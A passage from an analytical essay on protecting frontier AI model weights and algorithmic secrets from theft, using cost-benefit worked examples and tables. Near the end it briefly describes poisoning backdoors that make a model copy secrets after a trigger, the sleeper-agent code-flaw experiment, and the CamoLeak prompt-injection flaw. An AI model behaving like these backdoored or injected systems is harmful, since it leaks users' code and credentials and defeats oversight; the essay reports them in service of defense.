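However, "ten times faster" can mean two things. It may mean that AI progress itself is ten times faster, or only that the lab has ten times as much research labour. Supporters of the argument concede that full state-proof security may matter less in the second case, if something else limits progress. The research production function from the discussion of compute shows how large the difference could be. With equal weight on labour and experiment compute, and the same number of chips for experiments, ten times the labour raises research output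 by these amounts:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with ten times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times |

At the lowest elasticity, ten times as much labour less than doubles research output. A lab should therefore consider how fast its models are improving, as well as how much work its agents do, before it accepts the costs of level 5.

There is also serious doubt that level 5 would work. Some security specialists think no set of measures could protect a file in daily use from a state's best effort for two years. They also expect companies to reject the isolation that level 5 requires and adopt something weaker under the same name. If they are right, a lab should plan for what happens after a theft and try to make the model less useful to a thief. Levels 3 and 4 would still stop many attackers, so this objection doesn't count against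 them.

### Cost when leads last months

Brundage, who estimated leads at a few months at most, thinks the main downside of security is slower research. If a lab divides its work into compartments, fewer people look at each problem. If the rules are annoying enough, researchers may leave for a competitor. He considers any measure that slows a company by half untenable, and he warns that the most extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. Requiring a security clearance, for example, would shut out many of the foreign researchers that American labs depend on.

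Brundage nevertheless favours very strong protection for the most important weights. He sketches a system in which several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and hardware at both ends of each cable would allow only certain kinds of data through. Staff could still use the model, because almost nobody needs direct access to its weights. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing these systems. But he expects protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets to be too expensive, because people can pass them on easily.

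A research model trained on those secrets blurs Brundage's distinction. Suppose a data centre limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 100 days to remove a one-terabyte model, which gives the lab plenty of time to notice. At the same average rate, a 300-kilobyte training recipe would get out in less than three seconds. A limit low enough to stop the recipe would also stop the model from answering its users. Brundage's design could therefore prevent theft of the model but still let the secrets it had learned leak through its answers.

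His point about delay is strongest when competitors are close behind. If a lab is four months ahead and new security slows its progress by 0.6 months a year, it loses 15% of that lead each year to any competitor that doesn't adopt similar security. The lab loses this time even if no one ever tries to steal its model.

### A worked example

The dispute over research models changes one number in this decision: how many months of lead a lab would lose in a theft. As an invented example, suppose that stronger security cuts the yearly risk of theft from 20% to 5% but slows progress by 5%, or 0.6 months a year. The lab would lose 12 months of lead in a theft if the portable-copy view is right, and three months if it is wrong.

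Let *p* be the probability that the portable-copy view is right. The expected saving from the upgrade is

0.15 × [12*p* + 3(1 − *p*)] = 0.45 + 1.35*p* months a year

The upgrade is worthwhile when this exceeds 0.6 months, which happens when *p* is more than 0.15 ÷ 1.35, or about 11%. A lab could think the portable-copy view is probably wrong and still have good reason to upgrade. Even if the view were certainly wrong, the upgrade would make up for three quarters of those 0.6 months.

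The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | The upgrade pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Security costs 0.4 months | Pays at any *p* |
| Security costs 1 month | 41% |
| Security costs 2 months | Never pays |
| Stronger security cuts the risk only to 10% | 33% |
| Risk falls from 10% to 2.5% | 56% |
| Theft costs 24 months if the portable-copy view is right | 5% |
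| Theft costs 6 months if the portable-copy view is right | 33% |
| Theft costs 1 month if the view is wrong | 27% |

How much protection slows research and how much it reduces the risk of theft matter at least as much as the argument about what the model contains. Labs know little about either. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much each RAND security level slows AI research, and the public record of weight theft is too thin to estimate a yearly risk from.

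The example also assumes a thief far enough behind the lab to gain 12 months by catching up. A competitor four months behind could gain at most four that way. If the theft shortens the lab's lead by four months when the portable-copy view is right and by three when it is wrong, the upgrade breaks even only when *p* is 100%. A state 16 months behind could gain the full 12. Brundage's worry about cost therefore fits competition among the leading companies better than it fits theft by a government far behind them.

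If competitors adopted the same measures under shared rules and slowed down too, the lab might lose only 0.3 months relative to them, and the upgrade would be worth making whichever view was right. This is a practical reason for a common security standard, and it supports Anthropic's distinction between what one company should do and what the industry should do.

Faster research doesn't by itself change the 11%. If research runs ten times faster, the progress handed over in a theft and the progress lost to a 5% slowdown both grow tenfold. A faster research model matters because it attracts more attackers and makes the portable-copy view more likely to be right. If the risk without the upgrade rose to 40% and the risk with it to 10%, the upgrade would be worthwhile at any *p*.

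### Reasons that hold under either view

A stolen model can do harm without helping anyone build a better one. A group that wants help with a weapon, for example, doesn't need to match the lab's research. RAND points out that once a model is stolen, its developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use.

Anthropic recommends protection against theft for this reason too. It says developers should at least guard against opportunistic theft if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. It recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind. A research model could cross either threshold well before it could replace a lab's researchers.

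In the worked example, the upgrade breaks even with *p* at zero if the lab counts the possible harm from misuse as equal to just one extra month of lost lead per theft. If it counts the harm as any greater, the upgrade is worthwhile under either view. Most of that harm would fall on the public, so a company that counts only its own lead will choose too little security.

The surrounding-assets view also supports strong security for a separate reason. An intruder who stays inside the lab's network and runs the model there also gets the lab's chips, scaffold, memory files and data, without having to copy a terabyte out undetected or build a cluster. Someone who thinks the weights are worth little alone should worry more about this kind of access, and securing the weight file won't prevent it. The lab has to check who gives its agents work and what the agents use computing time for.

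Attackers could also tamper with a research model. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that they worry about poisoned training data, which could make a model behave normally until a certain phrase or date and then copy secrets somewhere less secure. In an experiment that the RAND team cites, Anthropic researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not as 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A model with access to every compartment would be an especially useful target for poisoning.

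### Putting less into the model

A lab can also reduce the damage from a theft, most simply by leaving its most valuable secrets out of training. It needs to check its documents, reinforcement learning tasks and agents' transcripts, because any of them can contain those secrets. Leaving secrets out wouldn't help much in Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a good enough AI researcher rediscovers the recipes.

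The lab's agents would still need the secrets for their work, so the lab could keep those secrets in a searchable store. Each agent should have only the permissions of the person it works for. If an agent can search everything and decide what to reveal, the lab has rebuilt the assistant RAND warns about. The store also lets the lab update a document, record who read it and withdraw access immediately.

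A searchable store has weaknesses too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub's Copilot Chat coding assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in material the assistant read, making it extract code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. An intruder with broad access might also copy the store directly, though separate keys and logs for each compartment would reduce that risk.

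A third design gives each compartment its own model. The lab could train one general model on public and less sensitive material, then fine-tune a copy for each compartment. Stealing one copy would reveal only one compartment's secrets, though the thief would still get the general model's research skill. Storing ten full copies of a one-terabyte model is affordable, but the lab would have to train, test and update all ten. No copy could connect an idea in one compartment with a problem in another.

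Fine-tuning a small set of added weights for each compartment would be cheaper. If each set were 1% of the size of a trillion-parameter model, it would take up about 10 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The lab could encrypt each set with its own key and load it only for authorised jobs, much as ISL3 recommends for other sensitive components. But a thief could copy 10 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, so these files would lack much of the protection that a large model gets from its size.

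The worked example can compare search with stronger security. Suppose that keeping secrets in search slows research by 0.2 months a year and, if the portable-copy view is right, reduces the progress lost to a theft from 12 months to six. The table gives the total expected loss from theft and slower research, in months of progress a year.

| Choice | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
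| No change | 0.78 | 1.14 | 2.04 |
| Stronger security | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Secrets in search | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Search and stronger security partly replace each other, because a lab with little risk of theft gains less from making each theft less damaging. Using both is best only if the portable-copy view is very likely to be right. The result depends heavily on how much search slows the lab's agents. If search set the lab back 0.05 months instead of 0.2, it would beat stronger security when *p* is 30%. A lab could measure the slowdown fairly easily by giving the same tasks to a model trained on its code and to one that can only search it.

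The table leaves out misuse, which would be a reason for stronger security. Removing a lab's training recipes from a model would not stop a thief from using it to attack a power grid.
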